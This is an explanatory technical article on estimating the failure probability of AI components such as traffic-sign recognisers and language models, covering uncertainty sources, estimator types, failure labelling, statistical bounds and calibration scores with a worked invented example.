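# Estimating the Uncertainty of an AI Component: Monitoring Probes, Statistical Models, Built-in Uncertainty and Error Predictors

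## What uncertainty in an AI component is and where it comes from

An AI component is a trained model that works as one part of a larger system. Some of its outputs are wrong, and the rest of the system usually has no direct way to identify them. Uncertainty estimation assigns an output a number that expresses how likely it is to be wrong. When that number is high, the system can respond. For example, a car can slow down and wait for a clearer camera image, and an assistant can decline to answer, look the matter up or pass the question to a person.

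A typical AI component is a neural network in a car that identifies the type of traffic sign in a camera image. Another is a language model that answers questions. The sign recogniser chooses from a fixed list of signs, and other instruments in the car, such as the GPS receiver and the rain sensor, provide data on the conditions under which it works. The language model can return any text, and often the question is the only evidence about the conditions.

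### Why specification and average accuracy fall short

Engineers who write conventional software specify what the program should do and check the code against that specification. Nobody can write a complete specification for sign recognition, because nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a stop sign. Instead, a training algorithm generalises from labelled examples. Kläs (2018) argues in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that developers can therefore specify the behaviour of such a component only in part, and cannot assure that it will behave as expected in all cases. Inspecting the trained model does not solve this problem, because engineers also lack adequate means to analyse what a network has learned (*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, 2024).

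The error rate measured in testing is an average over the test set. Suppose a traffic sign recogniser is wrong on 1% of all signs. If 95% of its images come from clear weather, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% come from fog, with an error rate of 10.5%, the average is still 1%, but the risk of an error in fog is about ten times that. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point with a medical test: a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case, not how reliable the test is on average. The average also depends on which test set is used. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) treats test accuracy as only one input to an assessment of uncertainty in operation, along with the quality of the test set and how well it represents real driving.

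### What the number means

An uncertainty estimate is the estimated probability that a given output is a failure, where a failure is an event that the developers have defined in advance. An estimator is the function that produces this number. Developers fit it on past cases for which they recorded some observations *o* and established whether the output failed, so that

*u*(*o*) ≈ P(failure | *o*).

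The observations can be anything available when the component runs, including the brightness of the image, the position of the car, the wording of the question, or values inside the network. For a numerical output, such as the distance to a sign, the estimator returns a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability.

The estimate depends on what the estimator observes. In the fog example, an estimator without any information about the weather should return 1%, and one that detects fog should return 10.5%. Both probabilities are correct, but only the second is useful in fog. No single estimate can be proved wrong. For example, a correct output does not contradict an estimated uncertainty of 10%. Developers therefore have to compare estimates with failures over many outputs, as Kläs notes.

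Some authors instead use "uncertainty" to mean how widely a model's predictions spread. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the dispersion of the model's predictive state and distinguishes it from confidence that the answer is correct. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, which Czarnecki and Salay take as their starting point, also describes uncertainty in terms of dispersion, but of the values one could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity.

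Dispersion can be high when failure is unlikely and low when failure is likely. A language model may answer "10 cents" once and "$0.10" the next time, so that its wording varies without any error. The more troublesome case is an error that the model repeats consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew fifteen random samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly, and found that some errors appeared in all fifteen. They tested semantic entropy, a measure of how far sampled answers differ in meaning, by its AUROC, which is the probability that the measure ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random correct one (0.5 is chance). For Llama3.1-8b on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors that did not. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors, but the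 number of repeated ones stayed level or rose slightly.

Reasoning before answering appears to strengthen the effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but the errors that remain are harder to detect from agreement between samples. Dispersion is best treated as one more input to an estimator, and its link to failure needs to be checked on labelled cases.

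### Three sources of uncertainty

To reduce or even measure the probability of failure, developers need to know its sources. Kläs describes a classification that he and Vollmer proposed in 2018, which divides these sources into model fit, input quality (which they call data quality) and scope compliance. They picture the three as layers of an onion, with each outer layer adding uncertainty to the one inside.

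**Model fit** is the uncertainty caused by the limits of the learned model itself. It remains even when the image is sharp and the car is where its developers expected it to be. For example, a recogniser trained on few images of a rare sign may mistake it for a more common sign of similar shape. Developers measure model fit by the error rate on clean, representative test data.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a language model cannot work one out from others. When DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, was asked for Kalai's own birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it. The paper relates such errors to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model that generates statements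 in effect performs this task on every candidate, and the paper proves that its rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task. For arbitrary facts, this implies a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model (one that has completed only the first stage of training, on a large body of text) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum applies even if the training text contains no errors, though a model that replies "I don't know" can avoid it.

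**Input quality** covers the additional uncertainty from poor inputs. Fog, low sun or dirt on the lens can make the recogniser handle a sign poorly that it otherwise handles well. Kläs defines this part as the uncertainty that developers observe in a test situation minus what model fit already explains.

Typing and dictation degrade a language model's inputs. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on clean questions and on versions altered in the ways that keyboards and transcription software alter text. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the models solved 71.8% of the clean questions on average. Accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points when the questions contained hits on neighbouring keys, by 5.7 when they were reworded as conversational speech, and by 26.3 when they were compressed, as some dictation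 tools do. Part of this last drop arose because compression sometimes changed what the question asked. On multiple-choice science questions, the same compression lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, so a defect's effect on one task is a poor guide to its effect on another. Extra reasoning recovered almost all of the loss from typing errors but did not reduce the loss from spoken wording.

**Scope compliance** concerns whether the component is working within its intended scope, the operating conditions its developers built and tested it for. Kläs gives the example of a recogniser tested on German traffic signs and then used on roads in the United States. A component can also end up outside its scope when conditions change where it is already in use. In 2017, for example, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs.

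Time has the same effect on language models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that their training data are a snapshot, while the facts keep changing. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) states that a model asked about events after the snapshot often gives an answer that is outdated or was never true. The error rate outside the scope is not necessarily high, but the test results no longer support any conclusion about it. This can also happen inside the nominal scope if the test set omits part of it, for example because the developers collected all their images in summer.

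There are finer classifications, such as Czarnecki and Salay's list of seven factors for perception in cars. Their factors include disagreement between the people who label the images and vagueness in a concept, such as who counts as a pedestrian, neither of which has a separate place in the three-part scheme. The three-part scheme has a practical advantage because each source calls for a different activity: testing on clean data for model fit, measuring the condition of the inputs for input quality, and monitoring the context of use for scope compliance.

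### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers more often divide uncertainty by whether it can be reduced. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that more data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model would reduce. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a person who does not speak Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about how a coin will land. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it, while the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin is aleatoric and would remain however much the person studied.

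The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty moves when the setting changes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap along a single feature. No model can separate them in the region of overlap, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. Adding a second feature separates the classes cleanly. Similarly, a recogniser that receives greyscale images cannot distinguish two signs that differ only in colour, however many such images it is trained on, but switching to a colour camera will help. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so adding a feature tends to raise epistemic uncertainty as it lowers aleatoric uncertainty.

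The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model class. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data arrives. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes two schools of thought about this error. One counts it as aleatoric because nothing removes it as long as the model is a line. The other counts it as epistemic because a curved model would remove it. The choice matters because a team that classifies an error as irreducible is likely to stop working on it. Uncertainty estimates can also make reducible error look irreducible. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that unaccounted-for model bias makes common methods overstate the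 aleatoric part and understate the epistemic part. A widely used entropy formula splits total uncertainty into these two parts, but the split is valid only relative to a fixed setting.

In conversation, whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on whether the language model can ask questions. If a user asks how tall the tower is without saying which tower, the model can resolve the ambiguity only if it can ask before answering. Some uncertainty is irreducible whatever the model can do. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the example of radioactive decay, which has randomness that no richer model could resolve under standard quantum mechanics. Little of the uncertainty in reading road signs or answering questions is of that kind.

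The two divisions do not line up, because model fit is not purely epistemic and input quality is not purely aleatoric. Kläs breaks model-fit error into bias (the model is too simple), variance (the model depends too much on the particular training sample) and an irreducible remainder, so model fit contains both kinds of uncertainty. Input quality does too, since fog can erase detail that no model could recover from that one image, yet training on more foggy images may still lower the error rate. Use outside the scope looks the most clearly epistemic, and Haußmann and colleagues classify a shift of domain that way because new data can resolve it. But some American signs will still stand behind trees after the developers have collected American images and retrained the recogniser. Both divisions are useful to developers, who can decide what to measure from the source of the uncertainty and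 whether more data or a better model is worth paying for from whether it is reducible.

### Four forms of estimator

Estimators come in four main forms, which differ in what they observe.

A monitoring probe is a small measuring function attached to a running component. A condition probe measures the component's inputs or surroundings. For example, it can measure the statistical distance between current inputs and the training data, which Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* presents as a check on whether the component is still in a familiar context. An activation probe reads the model's internal values, and is often a small classifier trained to distinguish the values behind wrong answers from those behind correct ones.

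A statistical error model is separate from the component and gives the component's error rate, or an error range, under the observed conditions. For the recogniser, it might be a table or a decision tree that returns one error rate for clear daylight and another for rain at night.

Built-in uncertainty comes from the component itself, through its design, its training or repeated sampling. The component returns a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output. The simplest version uses a classifier's softmax scores, which are positive numbers that add to one across the classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) reports that researchers widely question these scores as a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) adds that built-in estimates usually account only for model fit.

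An error predictor is a separate model, or a large added module, trained to predict the failures of another model. According to Kläs, one reason for the separation is that knowing an image has low resolution does not help a network recognise a sign, so training tends to discard that information, even though it is useful for estimating the risk of error.

| Form | What it observes | Labels it needs | Source it mainly addresses |
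|---|---|---|---|
| Condition probe | Inputs, sensor readings, place and time | None for the reading; failure labels to turn it into a probability | Input quality, scope compliance |
| Activation probe | Internal values of the model | Outputs marked correct or wrong | Model fit |
| Statistical error model | Measured conditions of use | Outputs marked correct or wrong, with the conditions recorded | Input quality |
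| Built-in uncertainty | The component's own probabilities or repeated samples | Usually none beyond ordinary training; failure labels to calibrate | Model fit |
| Error predictor | Inputs and outputs, sometimes internal values | Outputs marked correct or wrong, usually many | Model fit, and input quality where the labelled cases vary in it |

Designs often combine these forms. The uncertainty wrapper in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates for AI* (2022) compares a car's GPS position with the intended scope and passes measurements of image quality to a decision tree, so it is both a condition probe and a statistical error model. Tan and colleagues fed one language model's answers into a second and trained a probe on the second model's internal values, which produced an error predictor built like an activation probe.

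## Defining a failure and collecting the observations

Before developers can fit an estimator, they have to label past outputs as correct or failed, and the labels depend on how they define a failure. They must settle what makes an output wrong, how much output each label covers, which operating conditions the cases come from and whose decision the estimate will inform. Changing any of these can change the failure rate even if the component stays the same.

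### What makes an output a failure

An error is a difference between the output and the required output. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) notes that an error is not necessarily a failure but can become one, for example by exceeding a specified bound. Defining failure this way requires someone to choose the bound.

A runway detector, for example, draws a box around the runway in a camera image. The usual measure of its accuracy is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels further right. The boxes share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, so the overlap is 60%. The detection is correct if the developers require an overlap of at least 50%, but a failure if they require 70%.

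Overlap may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) studies a landing system that crops the image to the predicted box and then looks for the runway's corners in it. A box that cuts off part of the runway can spoil this step even if the overlap is high. The paper scores detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector finds the runways and gives its correct boxes more confidence than its wrong ones. One detector scored 96.88% on the usual overlap criterion and 0.77% when the box also had to contain the whole runway.

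Developers can also define failure by what happens to the whole system. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a controller steers by those estimates. The researchers compared two sets of labels. One marked images where the network's error exceeded a threshold, and the other marked images from which the aircraft would leave the runway. The two sets differed because the aircraft stayed on the runway despite large errors in some positions and left it after small errors in others. Changing the threshold did not solve this. System-level labels are closer to the outcome developers care about, but they depend on the controller, so developers who change the controller need new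 labels.

Only some errors may matter to the person or program using the estimate. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) ranks misread signs by risk. For example, reading a 60 km/h limit as 120 could lead to dangerous speeding. A speed controller may therefore need the probability that the reading is too high. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) similarly relates uncertainty to a particular safety-critical failure mode, such as an output that is too high. A company that uses the same recogniser to update road maps would count every misreading as a failure. One component can have an estimator for each purpose, provided that each estimate is reported with the definition of failure it uses.

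### Deciding whether a text answer is correct

For a language model, the developers have to decide when two texts give the same answer. Exact match requires the answer to be identical to a reference, so "$0.10" fails if the reference is "10 cents". A looser rule, such as ROUGE-1, counts shared words. ROUGE-1 combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital is Paris", the score is 0.4, so the answer counts as correct with a cut-off of 0.3 but wrong with a cut-off of 0.5. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) lists cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 for this measure in research on uncertainty.

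Developers can also compare meanings, usually by asking another language model to judge the answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared string-based scoring with a language-model judge's labels for 36 models on 15 tasks. Human evaluators agreed with 97.5% of the judge's labels on a sample. For questions about a given passage, string-based scoring lowered Gemma-3 4B's measured accuracy by 30.8 percentage points, often because correct answers contained more words than the reference. For mathematics problems, it lowered Llama-3 70B's measured accuracy by 30.4 points, mainly because the model did not put its answer in the requested format and the scoring program could not find it. An estimator fitted to string-based labels would partly learn to predict wordiness and formatting.

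The choice of grading method matters less when the possible answers are few and short. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, a string match and a model judge agreed on 97.9% of 128,613 answers to closed questions.

Judges also make mistakes, and researchers seldom check for them. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automated labels, and only 14 of the 61 compared the labelling method with human judgement. They then had people label answers from four models and tested seven uncertainty measures against both human and automated labels. For one model on ambiguous questions, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.79 with human labels but averaged 0.42, which is below chance, with labels from the worst judges. Judges whose labels matched human labels about equally often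 still produced different rankings of the measures, so high agreement is not a sufficient check. However, about 100 hand-labelled answers for each model and data set were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

The pattern of labelling errors matters as well as their number. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that flipping each label at random with probability *q* changes an AUROC of *A* to *A*(1 − 2*q*) + *q*. With 10% of labels flipped, 0.90 falls to 0.82. Random flips affect all methods in the same way, but a judge that is systematically wrong about certain answers can change which method looks best. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging results over several judges, or using tasks such as programming, where a program can check the answer exactly.

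Even random labelling errors matter a lot when failures are rare. If 2% of outputs fail and a labelling method randomly flips 1% of labels, it marks about 2.96% of outputs as failures, and about a third of those are actually correct.

Developers may also want to count an output as a failure when its source does not support it, even if it is true. For example, a model that summarises a contract can state something true that the contract does not contain. Detecting such failures means checking the summary against the contract instead of a reference answer. Liang and colleagues found that 146 of the 159 papers they surveyed assessed uncertainty against correctness and only 11 against support from the source.

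### The unit and the intended scope

Each label applies to a unit, which may be a single output, a batch of outputs or a step of a task. A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, so its developers can label each image or each sign. In a system that warns pilots of vehicles on the runway, *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) treats all the camera images taken while the system follows one object as a single case. With text, the unit can be a word, a claim or the whole answer. An answer with one false claim in ten has a failure rate of 10% by claim, but counts as a failure if it is labelled as a whole.

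Converting a failure rate from one unit to another, such as from images to signs, requires knowing how failures cluster. Suppose a recogniser receives 20 images of each sign and misreads 2% of all images. It misreads 33% of signs at least once if the misreadings are independent, but only 2% if it misreads either all 20 images of a sign or none.

The sample also has to suit the unit being scored. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) tested two models that group photographs by person. They scored the models on pairs of photographs, using the F-score, which combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. One model scored 0.73 on all 40 people but averaged 0.90 on random samples of ten people, because a small sample contains proportionally fewer pairs of different people to confuse. The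 other scored 0.87 either way. A developer relying on a ten-person sample would have picked the worse model 66% of the time.

The cases should come from the whole intended scope. For a sign recogniser, the developers might specify the country, types of road, range of lighting and camera model, and then collect images in the proportions in which these conditions occur. Rare conditions need particular care because a sample can miss them. In another experiment, Binette and Reiter repeatedly drew 2,000 cases from data on 20,640 Californian neighbourhoods, trained two models to predict house prices and estimated each model's error from the same 2,000 cases. In 75% of the repetitions, the worse model had the lower estimated error. Its typical error was in fact nearly three times the other model's, because it made absurd predictions for a few unusual neighbourhoods that the samples tended to miss.

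Developers should store each observation in the form that the estimator will receive in operation. If a person looking at an image notes light rain but the car's rain sensor reads zero, the estimator has to learn from the zero. Developers should also record which sign the image shows, the date and the model version, because these details determine how they can divide the data.

### Training, calibration and test sets

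Developers fit the component on a training set. The estimator needs further labelled cases, ideally in three separate sets. Developers fit the estimator on the first, use the second (the calibration set) to turn its scores into probabilities, bounds or ranges, and use the third (the test set) to check the finished estimator.

The component's own training cases are unsuitable for any of these purposes, because a network can fit the examples it has seen. Suppose a recogniser misreads 0.1% of its training images and 2% of new ones. An estimator fitted on the training images would underestimate the failure rate on new images by a factor of 20. Mixing old and new images only makes the problem harder to notice. If half of the test images came from the training set, the measured rate would be 1.05%, about half the true one.

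Reusing the cases that shaped the estimator has a similar effect. Suppose the developers divide 2,000 images into 20 groups of 100 and look for a group with a low failure rate, but the true rate is 2% in every group. Each group has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of having no failures, so the chance that at least one of the 20 has none is about 94%. The developers would probably find a group that looks perfectly safe, and they would need fresh cases to discover that it is no safer than the rest. The same problem arises when developers repeatedly check a test set while making changes.

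Related cases belong in the same set. If ten images show the same sign and seven are in the training set, the other three are a poor test of performance on new signs. Developers should therefore divide the data by sign, and by patient, user or source document in other applications.

Chakraborty and colleagues went further and withheld whole conditions from training and calibration. They trained a detector of system failures on 240,000 images of three runways in the morning and at night. They used 40,000 calibration images from the same conditions to set a threshold meant to catch 99.5% of failures. They tested the detector on evening images, including images of two new runways. It caught 99.2% of failures on average, and between 98.1% and 99.9% depending on the runway and the clouds. The shortfall is small, but it illustrates that a rate estimated on a calibration set applies only to cases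 that resemble that set.

### What a count of failures can prove

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, a test of 300 trials would pass without a failure 4.9% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is exactly 5%:

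(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million. The 95% means that, over many such tests, the bound would be lower than the true rate at most 5% of the time.

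If there are failures, the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, extends the same reasoning. After *k* failures in *n* trials, it is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. Statistical software gives the solution directly, as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.57%, and bringing it back to 1% takes 473 trials with only that one failure.

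Many programs return a two-sided 95% interval by default, which leaves 2.5% on each side. For no failures in 300 trials, the upper end of that interval is 1.2%, so a report should state whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided.

The calculation assumes that the developers fixed the number of trials in advance and did not change the component during testing. If they retrain the recogniser after a failure and rerun the same 300 images, a run with no failures no longer supports the 1% bound, because they have adapted the recogniser to those images.

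### When observations are not independent

Twenty images of the same sign provide less information than images of twenty different signs, because a sign behind a branch will probably cause trouble in all of them. Let *m* be the number of images per sign and *r* the correlation between failures in two images of the same sign. The failure of a single image is a yes-or-no variable with variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). The number of failures among *m* independent images has variance *mv*. With correlation, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of images adds *rv*, so the variance becomes *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. The factor by which it grows is the design effect:

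design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Suppose the developers have 10,000 images of 500 signs, 20 of each, and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the images provide about as much information as 10,000 / 6.7 ≈ 1,500 independent images. If the recogniser misreads 2% of them, the upper bound is about 2.7%, compared with 2.25% for 10,000 independent images. Dividing by the design effect is an approximation, but ignoring the dependence gives a bound that is too low. The same error can occur with repeated images of one patient's blood cells.

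The difference is larger in relative terms when nothing fails. Treating the 10,000 images as independent would give a bound of 0.03%, but the corrected bound is 0.2%. Without any failures, the developers cannot estimate *r* from the data. The cautious choice is to set it to 1, which treats each sign as a single observation and gives a bound of 0.6%.

### An invented data set for the sign recogniser

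As a running example with invented figures, suppose developers collect 10,000 images in normal operation, each of a different sign, and treat them as independent. Each image is one observation, and any misread sign is a failure. The recogniser misreads 200 signs. The developers also record the conditions for each image, and they classify every image taken through a dirty lens as "dirty lens", whatever the weather.

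| Condition | Images | Misread | Observed failure rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% | 0.65% |
| Rain or darkness | 1,800 | 90 | 5% | 5.9% |
| Dirty lens | 200 | 70 | 35% | 41% |
| All images | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 2.25% |

Images taken through a dirty lens make up 2% of the total but 35% of the failures. The bound on their failure rate is six percentage points above the observed rate because there are only 200 of them, and the most direct way to tighten it is to collect more. If the developers did so deliberately, they would need to correct the overall failure rate. With equal numbers of images from the three conditions, the unweighted average failure rate would be 13.5%, although the recogniser would still misread 2% of signs in normal operation.

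## Scores for judging an uncertainty estimate

A single output cannot show whether its uncertainty estimate was right, so developers judge estimates over many outputs. For example, if the true probability of failure were 1%, 5% or 35%, the component would misread about 18, 90 or 630 of 1,800 images, and developers could tell these cases apart by counting. Data sets record whether an output was correct but rarely how uncertain it should have been. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that this is why most measures of uncertainty quality are statistics over a whole data set.

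The examples below use the invented data for the sign recogniser. It misreads 200 of 10,000 images: 0.5% of the 8,000 taken in clear daylight, 5% of the 1,800 taken in rain or darkness, and 35% of the 200 taken through a dirty lens. For simplicity, the examples treat these observed rates as the true ones and score the estimates on the same images.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate *u* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output:

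BS = (1/*n*) Σ (*u*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. If an output fails with probability *p*, the expected score of the estimate *u* is

*p*(1 − *u*)² + (1 − *p*)*u*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*u* − *p*)².

This is smallest when *u* = *p*, so an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score has three parts. Let group *k* contain all outputs with the estimate *u*ₖ, and let *w*ₖ be its share of the data and *p*ₖ its observed failure rate. With an overall failure rate of *p*,

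BS = *p*(1 − *p*) − Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *p*)² + Σ *w*ₖ(*u*ₖ − *p*ₖ)².

The terms are the variance, the resolution and the unreliability. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the first two from the law of total variance. Under this law, the variance of the outcomes equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' failure rates. The variance term depends only on how often the component fails. Resolution is high if the estimator separates outputs with different failure rates, and unreliability is low if its estimates match those rates.

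An estimator that returns 2% for every image has zero unreliability and zero resolution, so its Brier score is the variance, 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Estimating 0.5%, 5% or 35% depending on the condition gives a resolution of 0.0025, which lowers the score to 0.0171. Images taken through a dirty lens account for 86% of that resolution, although they make up 2% of the data.

The improvement is only 13% because knowing the condition leaves most individual failures unpredictable. Brier scores from different test sets are hard to compare, since the variance changes with the failure rate. The percentage improvement over a constant estimate on the same data is better for comparing them.

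The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small estimates. If an output fails, an estimate of 1% adds 0.980 to the sum and an estimate of 0.01% adds 0.9998. The negative log-likelihood, another proper scoring rule, adds −ln *u* for a failure and −ln(1 − *u*) for a correct output, so for the same failure, the two estimates add 4.6 and 9.2. It suits applications that rely on very low estimates, but a single failure with an estimate of zero makes the score infinite.

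### Calibration error and its dependence on bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only whether the numbers match the failure rates. Developers sort the outputs into bins by their estimates and average the gap between the mean estimate *ū*_b and the observed failure rate *p*_b, weighted by the number of outputs *n*_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*n*) |*ū*_b − *p*_b|.

The maximum calibration error is the largest of these gaps. Liang and colleagues point out that a constant estimate equal to the average has an ECE of zero but provides no ranking. The 2% estimator is an example.

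The ECE also depends on how the estimates are binned. Suppose an estimator returns 1.4% for clear daylight, 1% for rain or darkness and 35% for a dirty lens. It understates the risk in rain by a factor of five. With ten bins of equal width, the first bin covers estimates from 0 to 10% and contains both clear and rainy images. Their mean estimate is 1.33%, which is also their combined failure rate, so the ECE is zero. A separate bin for each estimate gives an ECE of 1.44 percentage points. Ten bins with equal numbers of images give 1.40 points, nearly all of the error. Equal-width bins are a poor choice when failures are rare, because most estimates are then small.

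Object detectors need a different comparison, because nobody can count all the places where a detector correctly found nothing. *Uncertainty consistency (calibration)*, the documentation of the AI testing tool Thetis, therefore compares confidence with precision, the share of detections that match a real object. It also describes a version of ECE that bins detections by their position in the image, since an estimate can be well calibrated in the centre but not near the edges.

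### Ranking failures and refusing outputs

AUROC, which measures discrimination, counts a tie between a failure and a correct output as half:

AUROC = P(*u*_failure > *u*_correct) + ½ P(*u*_failure = *u*_correct).

The 200 failures and 9,800 correct readings form 1,960,000 pairs. The constant estimate produces a tie in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. With estimates by condition, the failure has the higher estimate in 1,393,300 pairs and 481,400 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so dividing them all by ten would not change it.

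Most warnings can be unjustified even when AUROC is high. If the system warns about every image taken in rain, in darkness or through a dirty lens, it catches 160 of the 200 failures, but only 8% of its 2,000 warnings concern a misread sign. A precision-recall curve shows this by plotting the share of warnings that are justified against the share of failures caught. The baseline for the area under this curve is the failure rate, here 2%, so the area is more informative than AUROC when failures are rare.

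If the system can refuse outputs, developers can plot a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts, and risk is the failure rate among them. Refusing the 2% of images taken through a dirty lens removes 35% of the errors and lowers the risk from 2% to 1.33%. Also refusing images taken in rain or darkness reduces coverage to 80% and risk to 0.5%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the safety gain, the remaining hazard and the consequences of lower availability.

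The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises all possible thresholds, and lower is better. It also falls when the component itself improves, so it does not isolate the quality of the estimates. The prediction rejection ratio corrects for this by comparing the estimator with random refusal and with an ideal order that refuses every failure first:

PRR = (AURC_random − AURC) / (AURC_random − AURC_ideal).

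For the estimates by condition, with images refused in random order within each condition, the three areas are 0.0200 for random refusal, 0.0060 for the estimator and 0.0002 for the ideal order. The ratio is therefore 0.71, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is ideal.

### Counting overconfidence separately

The Brier score and ECE treat estimates that are too high and too low alike. In a car, an estimate that is too high may cause unnecessary braking, but one that is too low may let the car act on a misread sign. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates for AI* therefore reports overconfidence separately, as the part of unreliability that comes from groups whose estimate is below the observed failure rate:

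overconfidence = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *u*ₖ)², summed over groups with *u*ₖ < *p*ₖ.

The table gives the scores of four estimators for the sign recogniser. The third uses the one-sided 95% upper bounds on the failure rates, and the fourth halves every rate. The ECE calculation puts each distinct estimate in its own bin.

| Estimates for clear, rain or dark, dirty lens | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence | ECE (percentage points) | AUROC |
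|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2%, 2% | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5%, 5%, 35% | 0.0171 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.65%, 5.9%, 41% | 0.0172 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.25%, 2.5%, 17.5% | 0.0178 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

The estimator that understates every risk by half has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated constant, because its resolution is greater than its unreliability. The upper bounds barely worsen the Brier score and avoid overconfidence on these data.

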